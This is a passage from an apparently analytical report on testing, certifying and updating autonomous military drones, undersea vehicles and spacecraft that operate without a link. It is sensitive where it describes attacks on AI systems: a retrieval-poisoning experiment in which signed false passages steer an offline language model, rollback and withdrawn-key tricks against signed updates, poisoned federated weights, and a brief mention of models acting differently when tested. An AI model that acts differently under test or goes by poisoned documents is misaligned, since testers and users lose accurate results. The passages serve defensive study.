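(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million support a rate below 1 in a million. The table also shows how much time and money these trials would take if each lasted ten minutes and destroyed a drone costing $300, the original price of a Molniya.

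| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Total flying time | Cost of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours | $90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours | $900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours | $9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 57 years | $900 million |

An army that launches thousands of drones a month could do the testing in the second row and perhaps the third. The testing in the last row is possible only in simulation, where the results are no more reliable than the simulator.

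These numbers apply only if the model never fails during testing. After one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1-in-1,000 claim, and after two they need about 6,300. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate allowed, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. When a trial fails, developers will be tempted to explain the failure away, fix the one case and resume counting, even though the fix creates a new model and the earlier trials no longer count in full. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives an example of such a fix from self-driving cars, where training on crash data produced evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

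### When the mission differs from the test

The formula assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the missions the drone will actually fly. Suppose they fly all 3,000 trials in clear weather, but a tenth of real missions take place in fog, where the drone fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 percent, fifty times the limit the trials seemed to support. Researchers call this distribution shift: the model receives a different mix of inputs from the one its developers used.

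Testing each combination of conditions separately soon requires too many trials. Five kinds of weather, four altitude bands, three cameras and five kinds of camouflage make 300 combinations, so 3,000 trials would cover each one only ten times. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate for that combination is below about 26 percent, a limit too high to be much use.

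Fairly small changes in the images can lower a model's accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, apparently because these were slightly harder. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and networks performed 40 to 45 percent worse than on other tests. Newer networks do better, and neither experiment involved drones, but a drone's camera also captures familiar objects from unfamiliar angles when the drone changes altitude or approaches from another side.

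According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A developer who tests only the laboratory version may therefore overestimate how well the network on the drone will perform.

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer and now a researcher at GovAI, also doubts that militaries have the data to cover their operating conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars work, yet it still uses remote operators to guide them through difficult situations. Nobody has comparable data from a battlefield, and a drone out of contact can't ask for guidance. A builder of uncrewed ships told Steckler that the ships are still worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins because there is too little training data.

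Enemy forces may try to fool the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms.

Steckler gives no success rates for these tricks, but a simple calculation shows why an average score is a poor guide. Suppose a network attacks 95 percent of the real missile launchers it sees and 95 percent of the plywood decoys. It scores 95 percent on a test with no decoys, but if the enemy puts out nine decoys for every real launcher, nine out of ten attacks hit decoys. The enemy can also look for a single weakness and use it repeatedly. A paint pattern that defeats the network might appear in only 1 of 10,000 test pictures, and then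 on every truck in the next convoy.

More random trials won't help much with this problem, so testers have to search for failures as an enemy would, by building decoys and trying different disguises. This is called red-teaming. Developers can fix the weaknesses testers find, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist, because the enemy may have more time or better ideas. With the most capable models, testers may also have to consider whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

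### The same flaw in every copy

Mechanical faults, such as a cracked propeller or a bad battery, vary from one drone to the next. But a flaw in a model's weights is in every copy, so all the copies are likely to make the same mistake under the same conditions.

Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the failures are independent, the force can expect about one a day, and more than five in a day less than once every four years. But if all the failures come from a shared flaw triggered by a rare condition, such as the first snowfall, the drones might fly without a mistake for 999 days and then all fail on the next. The average is the same in both cases. Remote override would be most valuable in the second case, because crews with a working link could call off most of the attacks once they saw the first few go wrong.

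Shared flaws also make the tests less informative. If testers fly 100 drones a day for 30 days, they have 3,000 flights, but all the flights on a given day have the same light and weather. In the extreme case, each day's flights all succeed or fail together, and the 3,000 flights are only as informative as 30 flights in different conditions. Thirty such flights without a failure would only support a failure rate below about 10 percent.

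Adding spare computers that run the same network doesn't solve the problem. Aircraft designers often fit two or three units so that the aircraft stays safe if one fails. If two independent units each fail once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million. But two copies of one network given the same image will mostly fail together, so the rate at which both fail stays near 1 in 1,000. A different network trained on different data would help more, though both networks may still make errors in the same fog.

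### What aviation authorities will approve

Civil aviation has dealt with the limits of testing for decades. Airliner designers have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Proving that by flying would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so designers combine testing with reasoning about the design, tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out.

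The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains why tracing software to its requirements doesn't work for neural networks. A network may have thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and nobody can link any of them to a requirement. Regulators therefore depend more heavily on tests, which can't show that a failure rate is very low. This helps explain why they have started with software whose failure would do little harm.

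The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assess a learned system before release, but they must assess each new version too. Assessing every version of a learning system is impossible, so the FAA treats such systems as a research topic. The AIA, a trade association for US aerospace companies, also wants regulators to distinguish between the two and begin with lower-risk uses.

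For now the FAA works case by case. The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough. Although the network was only one component, the FAA didn't relax its requirements, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. But Collins had deliberately chosen an easy case, since a pilot sees every recommendation and can ignore it. The agreement is therefore a poor precedent for a machine that acts on its own output without human supervision.

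EASA preferred to write general guidance first. The version from March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. At first, EASA would accept only systems trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in the two most safety-critical of aviation's five classes. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On June 3, 2026, EASA released a draft of the next guidance, which also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The latter would include a civilian drone that has lost its link. Comments closed on August 12.

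The two authorities hope to share a standard that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing together (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), say the first edition will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and don't change in operation, and will exclude the two most critical classes. One ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the drafting committee missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a new target of December 31.

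Publishing the draft may not settle the matter. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. The FAA's concern seems right for a machine that will lose contact. A careful process makes a good model more likely, but if a flaw gets through, nobody will be able to correct it during the mission.

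The limits on critical uses are looser for small drones. A system's class depends on the harm its failure could cause, and losing an airliner is far worse than losing a 500-gram camera drone. The FAA's roadmap suggests that on small drones, even systems that could cause a loss of control might belong in the second-lowest class, and it describes such drones as a good place to gain experience.

Butler and colleagues think that exhaustive testing before release will become infeasible for fleets of millions of drones whose models keep changing. They propose verifying the critical parts mathematically and monitoring the drones continuously in service. This sounds reasonable for delivery drones with good coverage, but the monitoring needs a communications link, which a drone in a contested environment may lose.

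### The Pentagon's test office

Civil certification doesn't apply to military weapons. In the United States, a separate law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. The armed services run most of these tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the test plans and reports to Congress on the results.

In May 2025, a Pentagon memorandum cut that office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. Two former directors warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." The services can still test their own weapons, but the cuts left far fewer people who can challenge a test plan without answering to the service that wants the weapon. This is a particular problem for AI because easy test conditions can make a weak network look excellent, and outsiders need time and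 expertise to notice.

Testing is slow and expensive even without an independent reviewer. Steckler cites a RAND report in which it accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, a newer version of the helicopter that strayed toward Washington in 2010, flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, so even six years of assessment didn't ensure that the aircraft was reliable.

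A short test programme can miss the most important problems. The US military fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, and they performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had not prepared them for the electronic warfare there. Steckler wants the Pentagon to rebuild its test staff, hire people to attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, and expand its simulators and test ranges.

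### Fielding first in wartime

Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years before the 2022 invasion to as little as two weeks. The case for doing so is strong. If an army can launch 1,000 drones a month and half hit their targets, six more months of testing would mean 3,000 fewer hits, and the people those hits might have protected could die before the results arrive. Combat also tests drones under real jamming and against real decoys, which no range can fully reproduce.

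Steckler accepts this argument for cheap drones with limited abilities, but wants close scrutiny of systems capable of complex operations. Weapons rushed into service can kill an army's own people. When the United States hurried the B-29 bomber into the Second World War, it lost more of the planes to engine problems than to enemy fire.

In Steckler's examples, more expensive systems are usually more complex, but that link may be weakening. Steckler writes that all uncrewed systems still need at least one human pilot, but the cheap Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia a month before the paper was published had apparently chosen its own target. Whether anyone can intervene in flight would be a better guide than price to how much testing a drone needs.

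The wartime case also assumes that the army suffers the consequences of a failure. Early fielding is easy to defend if the 3,000 misses in the example only waste drones, but if 1 miss in 100 kills a bystander, 30 people die who had no part in the decision. More testing might have saved some of them, but the delay might have led to other deaths, and an army at war is unlikely to weigh the two impartially.

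A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it." That works when a pilot can see the failure. An attack drone without a radio doesn't return or send back video, so its crew may not know whether it hit an ammunition depot or an apartment building, and may go on launching a faulty model for weeks. An army in a hurry could reduce this risk by flying the first few hundred drones with a video link and a pilot ready to take over, and removing the link only after someone has reviewed the recordings.

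## Models that change in the field

A fixed model gets worse as its surroundings drift from its training data. Suppose a network recognises every enemy truck on the day testers approve it, but each month the enemy disguises a tenth of the trucks the network can still recognise. After six months, the network finds 53 percent of the trucks. With weekly retraining, it would still find about 98 percent just before each update.

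But each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so developers have to choose between a well-tested model that is becoming outdated and a newer one that has been tested less. The choice is hardest for a machine out of contact, because nobody can notice a bad change and reverse it during the mission.

Field adaptation is any change to a model's parameters or stored knowledge after it has been sent out. The table compares the four main forms.

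| Form | What changes | Source of the new information | Can people test the result before use? | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during operation | Potentially all the weights | The outcomes of the machine's own actions | No | None |
| Test-time adaptation | Usually a small share of the weights | The unlabelled pictures the machine is processing | No | None |
| Retraining at a forward base | Potentially all the weights | Recordings from earlier missions | Yes | Brief contact to collect data and load the new model |
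| Replacing stored knowledge | Documents in which the model looks things up | Whoever publishes the documents | Yes | Brief contact, or a memory stick |

### Learning without supervision

A delivery robot could learn during operation how well its wheels grip different surfaces. It predicts how much they will slip on gravel, drives over it and measures the actual slip. After each surface, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The robot can do this because its own wheels provide the correct answer. A reconnaissance drone that labels a vehicle as an army truck usually receives no confirmation of whether it was one, and an attack drone that flies into its target is destroyed on impact, when it might have learned from the result.

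Learning can go wrong over time even when the robot trains on the right answers. The weights that store a new lesson also store old ones, so training on gravel can worsen the robot's predictions for wet grass, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy was 89 percent on an early task but only 77 percent on the last, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used neurons largely prevented the decline.

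Language models show a similar mix of gains and losses. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model write study notes on a passage, then trained it on those notes. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from 33 to 47 percent. But as the model was trained on more passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

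Test-time adaptation does without the right answers and uses the model's own confidence instead. A well-known method, Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to category i. If the network rates a vehicle in fog as 70 percent likely to be a truck and 30 percent likely to be a bus, the entropy is 0.88 bits. With probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. For each new batch of pictures, Tent adjusts the settings that rescale signals between the network's layers to reduce the entropy. On photographs with simulated fog, blur and noise, this reduced a standard network's error rate from 59.5 to 44.0 percent.

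The weakness is that lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the vehicle in the fog is a bus, the same adjustment increases the network's confidence in the wrong answer. A network can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every picture the same answer with complete certainty, and it can drift toward this as it keeps adapting.

Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods in 2023 on a long stream of pictures whose simulated damage changed slowly. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that had never adapted, even though some were designed to prevent such a collapse. Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found the same year that adaptation also becomes unstable when pictures arrive one at a time, when conditions are mixed, or when one category dominates for a while. For example, a drone following a column of trucks would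 see mostly trucks for hundreds of frames.

Press and colleagues addressed this by restoring the original weights at regular intervals, which did as well as or better than every method they compared it with. This suits a machine out of contact because its onboard computer can store the approved weights and reload them on a timer. The reset limits how long a drone flies with a bad adaptation, but the drone may attack something before the next reset.

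### Pooling lessons between machines

One machine sees only a few conditions, so developers may want a whole fleet to learn together. Federated learning lets it do so without sending its pictures to a central server. The server sends every machine the same model. Each machine trains its copy on its own data and returns the altered weights, and the server averages them:

new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

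In each round, the machines train on their own examples and return their updated weights to a server. The server averages these weights in proportion to the number of examples each machine used, then sends out the result for the next round. If training takes 100 rounds, a fleet that connects every hour finishes in about four days, while one that connects once a week needs nearly two years. A machine that misses ten rounds returns changes to a model that the others no longer use.

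Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider federated learning a natural fit for the C1 and C2 regimes, marginal for C3 and impractical for C4. Federated learning is also hard to undo, because it averages the weights from every machine. If an enemy captures one machine and uses it to send back corrupted weights, the operators can't simply subtract them from later versions of the model.

### Retraining at a forward base

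Staff at a base can retrain a model between missions, when they have time to look at the data and test the result. Russia's Mushtra-E and the US Navy's Project AMMO are both built around this cycle.

Mushtra-E is a system for retraining the neural networks on military reconnaissance drones. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt developed it with GosNIIAS, a state aviation research institute. According to CSIS, it automates the whole cycle, from taking in and checking new data to retraining the network and putting it back on the drone. It comes in three versions, for large drones at permanent airbases, tactical units in the field and air force headquarters, and users can link the versions into a hierarchy. A field unit could therefore update its own network without waiting for a central laboratory.

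The system accepts only trusted data from the user's own drones, which keeps sensitive pictures in-house and makes it harder for an outsider to insert doctored ones. But the enemy can still influence what those drones photograph. If the people checking the data mistake a plywood missile launcher for a real one, the next version of the model will be more likely to make the same mistake.

CSIS describes how Mushtra-E is meant to work but gives no results from its use. Kronshtadt's record is a reason for doubt, because CSIS concludes that the company promised more than it could build. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

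More is known about AMMO, which keeps mine-hunting software on underwater drones up to date. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, started it with the Navy in 2022. The software searches sonar images for mines, which look different in the images depending on the seabed. A DIU official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the floor of the Red Sea doesn't resemble the seabed near Hawaii.

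According to DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, the Navy has to monitor how the model performs after release, get the data off the drone, retrain the model, convert it for the drone's chip, validate it and load it again. Crews used to lift a drone out of the sea to load a new model. Bloomberg reported that they could now send it by radio when the drone surfaced, and that the time to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week.

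Other accounts give similar figures. ExecutiveBiz reported a 97 percent cut in update time at an exercise in autumn 2023, which matches a drop from six months to six days. The contractor Domino Data Lab also puts deployment at six days, and its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* adds that retraining fell from 12 months to six days. All these numbers trace back to DIU or its contractors, but the Navy has kept buying. The first contracts, with five companies, had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a larger deal that went beyond mines, and in April 2026 Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

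By then the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian*, quotes Domino's chief operating officer as saying drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The example was hypothetical and came from the vendor, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

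The published figures measure speed and labour, and none gives the share of mines the drones miss. DIU says the software halves the time needed to search the seabed, shortens missions by two days and reduces the number of sailors needed by ten. But a network that flags fewer objects saves time even if some of the objects it ignores are mines. If sailors review only the pictures it flags, they can dismiss false alarms such as fish traps but won't see the mines it missed.

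A six-day cycle also leaves little time for testing. The Navy can run a new version on old recordings in hours, which is a good check for forgetting, but it will have few recordings of a newly discovered mine. If the new version finds that mine in all 20 test images, this only rules out a miss rate above about 14 percent. The new version may still be far better than one that has never seen the mine. Fast updates are therefore easy to justify here, especially because the drones search for mines and people decide what to do with them.

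### Replacing what a model looks up

A language model's weights hold much of its knowledge, but the model can also draw on documents stored alongside it. Changing these documents does not change the weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this arrangement in October 2026 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The computer had 16 GB of memory, and the software had no network access.

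Their system turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then finds the passages with the closest embeddings and puts those passages into the prompt. The model has to answer from them or reply that it can't.

The library held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. Of the 300 test questions, 100 had answers in the library. Another 100 were trick questions on topics the library covered, worded to resemble a passage that didn't contain the answer. The last 100 were about seven articles the researchers had left out. The researchers compared three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, all at 4 bits, and varied the number of passages for the middle size.

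| Parameters | Passages in the prompt | Correct answers to answerable questions | Trick questions declined | Median time | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 27% | 47% | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3 billion | 1 | 45% | 80% | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3 billion | 3 | 75% | 66% | 22 s | 174 J |
| 3 billion | 5 | 52% | 68% | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7 billion | 3 | 75% | 71% | 50 s | 399 J |

The two larger models tied only when any reply containing the right answer counted as correct. Under a stricter measure that penalised extra words, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74 percent and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 31 percent. The smaller model's typical answer was 12 tokens long, and the larger model's was two. A technician with a repair manual might accept the longer answer to save 28 seconds.

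The model performed worse with five passages than with three. The search included the right passage equally often in both cases (98 percent of the time), but with five, the model declined more questions it could have answered and made more mistakes on the ones it did answer, probably because the extra text interfered.

All the models declined at least 91 percent of the questions about the missing articles, but they did much worse on the trick questions. The researchers tried three additional checks. The simplest caught replies that cited a passage but contained no answer, which the smallest model gave to 30 percent of all questions. Counting these as refusals lowered the share of wrong replies among its answers from 81 to 46 percent. This didn't make the model more accurate, since its real answers were still 27 right and 23 wrong.

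The second check blocked an answer when even the best passage was too dissimilar to the question. On fresh questions, it stopped 88 percent of those about missing articles but only 28 percent of the trick questions, because a trick question closely resembles a passage in the library. Adding it to the first check raised the share of trick questions that the 7-billion model declined from 77 to 84 percent, but reduced the model's correct answers by 7 percentage points. The third check used another small network to judge whether a passage supported the answer, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

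Part of the problem is that a wrong answer can come straight from the library. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered a trick question, its words matched a retrieved passage 96 percent of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, because the researchers didn't check whether another passage answered the question. The test covered only one device, one model family and one set of encyclopedia articles, so the percentages may be quite different for a ship's maintenance manuals.

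### What a signature proves

Preparing the library's embeddings took the Raspberry Pi nearly 29 minutes, while checking that a finished library was authentic took about 4.5 milliseconds. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to prepare the documents elsewhere and send them as a bundle, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call a knowledge pack.

To sign a pack, the publisher runs each file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing even one letter in a file gives a different hash. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a secret key. The device has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The device verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. These checks work without a link, and the same method protects updates to a model's weights.

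The researchers attacked their own device with nine bad packs. Signature and hash checks stopped three: one with an altered passage, one with a search index from a different build and one from an unknown signer. The six that passed were an old version, a reissue of the current version, an expired pack, a pack for a different embedding model and two packs signed with a key the publisher had withdrawn.

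An old version of a model still has a genuine signature, so a device that checks only signatures will accept it. An attacker who knows of a flaw in version 9 could save a copy and install it on a device that already has version 12, which is called a rollback. A version counter prevents this. Once the device has recorded that it installed version 12, it refuses any version that isn't higher. A publisher who wants to return to the contents of version 11 therefore has to sign them again as version 13.

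A counter doesn't help if someone intercepts version 13, because the device can't detect that it is missing an update. An expiry date limits how long the device will accept an outdated pack, but the device needs a reliable clock to enforce it. A device that sets its clock by GPS might accept an expired pack if an enemy spoofs an earlier date. Designers also have to decide what the device should do when its installed pack expires and no new one arrives, a choice much like the one between returning and continuing after a lost link.

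After the researchers added version, expiry, compatibility and key checks, the device rejected all nine packs in almost the same time as before. They first had to fix a mistake in their own software, which checked whether the key named in the manifest was still valid but accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted. An attacker could therefore sign with a withdrawn key and name the current one. A device out of contact can reject a withdrawn key only if it has already received notice of the withdrawal.

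None of these checks covers what the documents say. The researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and wrote five short passages for each. Each passage repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added the 150 passages to the library and signed the new pack with the publisher's real key, and it passed every check.

The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. The similarity check was useless, because a passage that repeats the question is more similar to it than a genuine passage is. The checks for support in the text caught only one of the 14 planted answers, because false passages supported the other 13.

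A signature shows who approved a pack and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the approver was honest, careful or well informed. An insider could sign a poisoned pack on purpose, and an honest publisher could sign one unknowingly after collecting documents from a source that someone else had tampered with. The planted passages were repetitive enough for an attentive editor to notice, but nobody could find a planted lesson in a retrained network by reading its weights.

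Replacing documents is the easiest form of field adaptation to supervise, and publishers can withdraw document packs one at a time. But packs supply facts rather than skills, so a maintenance assistant could use one to look up a pump recall, while a mine hunter's sonar network couldn't use one to learn to recognise a new type of mine.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same choice between stale and untested models. A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a set of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

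According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a company's change control plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the company will develop, test and release them, including the score each new version has to reach. The third weighs their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again, but anything that departs from the plan may need a new application.

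The FDA's guidance isn't binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes qualify only if they are specific, limited and verifiable, and don't alter the device's intended use. The company also has to state whether software or people will make each change, and whether it will apply to every device or only some. Other countries may follow, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for these predetermined change control plans.

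When a company seeks clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with an older one that has a change plan, US law requires it to use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. The same principle would be useful well beyond medicine, including for models that are retrained weekly. If each version may score half a percentage point below the last, a model could lose 26 points in a year without failing a check. Requiring each version to stay within half a point of the original would prevent this.

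The approach suits retraining at a base. A navy could approve in advance updates that train a model to detect new mine types with the same drone and sonar, as long as each version still found the old mines and passed a test on recordings it hadn't trained on. People would run the test before the drone left and wouldn't deploy a version that failed.

The FDA's approach fits much less well once the machine is out of contact. Its guidance does cover software that changes itself automatically, so learning in the field isn't excluded in principle. But somebody has to verify the changes, and a drone over a battlefield has no labelled pictures of whatever it has just encountered. It could carry 500 labelled pictures from before launch and test itself after each change. This would take about three seconds at the 158 pictures a second that NVIDIA measured for a simple classifier. If the test found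 a collapse in accuracy or serious forgetting, the drone could reload the approved weights, but the test couldn't show whether what the drone had just learned was correct.

If 1,000 drones each adapt to what they see, the army has 1,000 slightly different models, none of which testers have examined. The drones are less likely to share every flaw, but investigators who recover one wreck would learn less about the others. An enemy who knows that a drone adapts also has a reason to show it misleading scenes, whereas hospitals don't have to worry much about patients disguising themselves to mislead the scanner.

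US military policy already addresses changes of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of Directive 3000.09, a weapon must go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Read literally, this rule would require a drone that adapts in flight to be tested again before it could attack. A plan made in advance might avoid this by letting the drone adjust to fog or a dirty lens, within fixed limits and with regular resets, while allowing new kinds of target to be added only at the base. But the network often uses the same weights to handle poor visibility and to recognize targets, so an adjustment that helps it see through fog may also change what it identifies as a truck.

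## Spacecraft and undersea vehicles

Space agencies and ocean scientists have worked for decades with machines they can't control in real time. They have had longer than drone makers to find out what goes wrong, and they publish more of what they find. Some of their methods would work on battlefield drones, but others depend on time and quiet surroundings that those drones don't have.

### How much a delay matters

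A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars at its closest to Earth and 22 minutes at its farthest. NASA's Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth (25.9 billion km) on November 18, 2026, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). A command now takes a day to reach it, so operators wait two days to see the result.

A delayed link can still carry all four functions of remote override. The harm from the delay depends on what the machine could run into before an answer arrives. The Mars rover Perseverance, run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), covered 246 m in two and a half hours on one drive, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The table uses that speed, about 2.7 cm per second.

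| Machine | One-way signal time | Distance covered during a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Survey submarine 10 km from its ship, at 1.5 m/s | 6.7 s, by sound | 20 m |
| Perseverance, Mars at its closest | 3 min | 10 m |
| Perseverance, Mars at its farthest | 22 min | 72 m |
| Voyager 1 | 24 h | 2.9 million km |

Voyager 1 travels by far the farthest during a signal's round trip, but it is very unlikely to hit anything because the space around it is nearly empty. A drone flying at 25 metres per second would cover 9 km during even the shortest signal round trip between Earth and Mars. Operators can drive a rover despite that delay because the rover is slow and the rocks around it don't move.

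Landing is the exception because a spacecraft can reach the ground before controllers on Earth learn that its descent has begun. When Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, and its signal took more than eleven to reach Earth.

### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

Controllers usually send a spacecraft a command sequence, a list of timed instructions. A sequence might have the spacecraft turn toward an asteroid at 14:00 and photograph it at 14:10. Separate software called fault protection monitors the spacecraft for problems.

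Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes monitors that compare a measurement, such as a voltage, with a threshold. If enough readings in a row cross the threshold, the monitor requests a response that engineers wrote in advance. Requiring several readings keeps one bad measurement from interrupting the mission.

Some faults develop too quickly for people to help. If a valve on the Saturn probe Cassini had failed to close while its fuel tanks were being pressurised, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, puts Cassini's round-trip signal time at about three hours. Under JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), the spacecraft handles a fault itself only if help from Earth isn't practical or the fault needs action within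 two weeks, and people handle all other faults.

The most general response is safe mode. The spacecraft ends its current sequence, switches off equipment it doesn't need and turns to keep its temperature within limits. It also switches to a wide-beam antenna, which doesn't need precise aiming, and waits. It should be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. When the goals of safe mode conflict, JPL puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and sending data third, so keeping the ability to intervene takes priority over keeping the ability to monitor.

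Entering safe mode can make a spacecraft miss observations. The Jupiter orbiter Juno entered it in April 2025 around its 71st close approach to the planet, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). Juno made these approaches only about once a month, so it lost observations that it couldn't repeat the next day. Fesq notes in *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* that unnecessary stops hurt missions, and is working on software that would diagnose and handle a fault without interrupting the mission.

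Stopping in response to a fault is sometimes worse than the fault itself. A probe that enters safe mode instead of firing its engine to enter orbit will fly past the planet. During such critical events, JPL's rules prioritise finishing the manoeuvre over the spacecraft's safety. Drone designers face the same choice between stopping and continuing, but a spacecraft has few critical events, and engineers know years ahead when most of them will happen.

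A spacecraft can also lose contact without any other sign of trouble. Cassini had a command-loss timer for this, which worked as follows:

1. Each command from Earth reset a countdown, usually to several days.
2. If the countdown reached zero, the software assumed that a fault was keeping commands out. It entered safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun, which from Saturn is always close to the direction of Earth, and waited 15 hours.
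3. If it still heard nothing, it switched to spare radio parts and other antennas in stages. After each stage it waited five to seven hours so that controllers could try again.
4. At the end it switched to its second main computer and started over. It would keep going until a command arrived.

A drone's mission timer ends the flight, whereas Cassini's timer was meant to restore contact with its controllers. Its designers treated a loss of contact as a sign that something on board had broken, which was a reasonable assumption near Saturn. Over a battlefield, jamming is the more likely cause, and a spare radio on the same frequency won't help. JPL states explicitly that fault protection doesn't have to guard against sabotage.

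### When the people make the mistake

JPL's rules don't require protection against operator errors either, but on Voyager 2 a preset routine provided some. On July 21, 2023, controllers sent commands that accidentally turned the probe's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe could no longer receive commands or return data, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). But it resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on October 15, so the loss of contact would probably have lasted 86 days at most.

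Controllers didn't want to wait, so they used a powerful ground antenna to send an order to turn back. They needed 37 hours to find out whether it had worked. Contact resumed on August 4, after two weeks.

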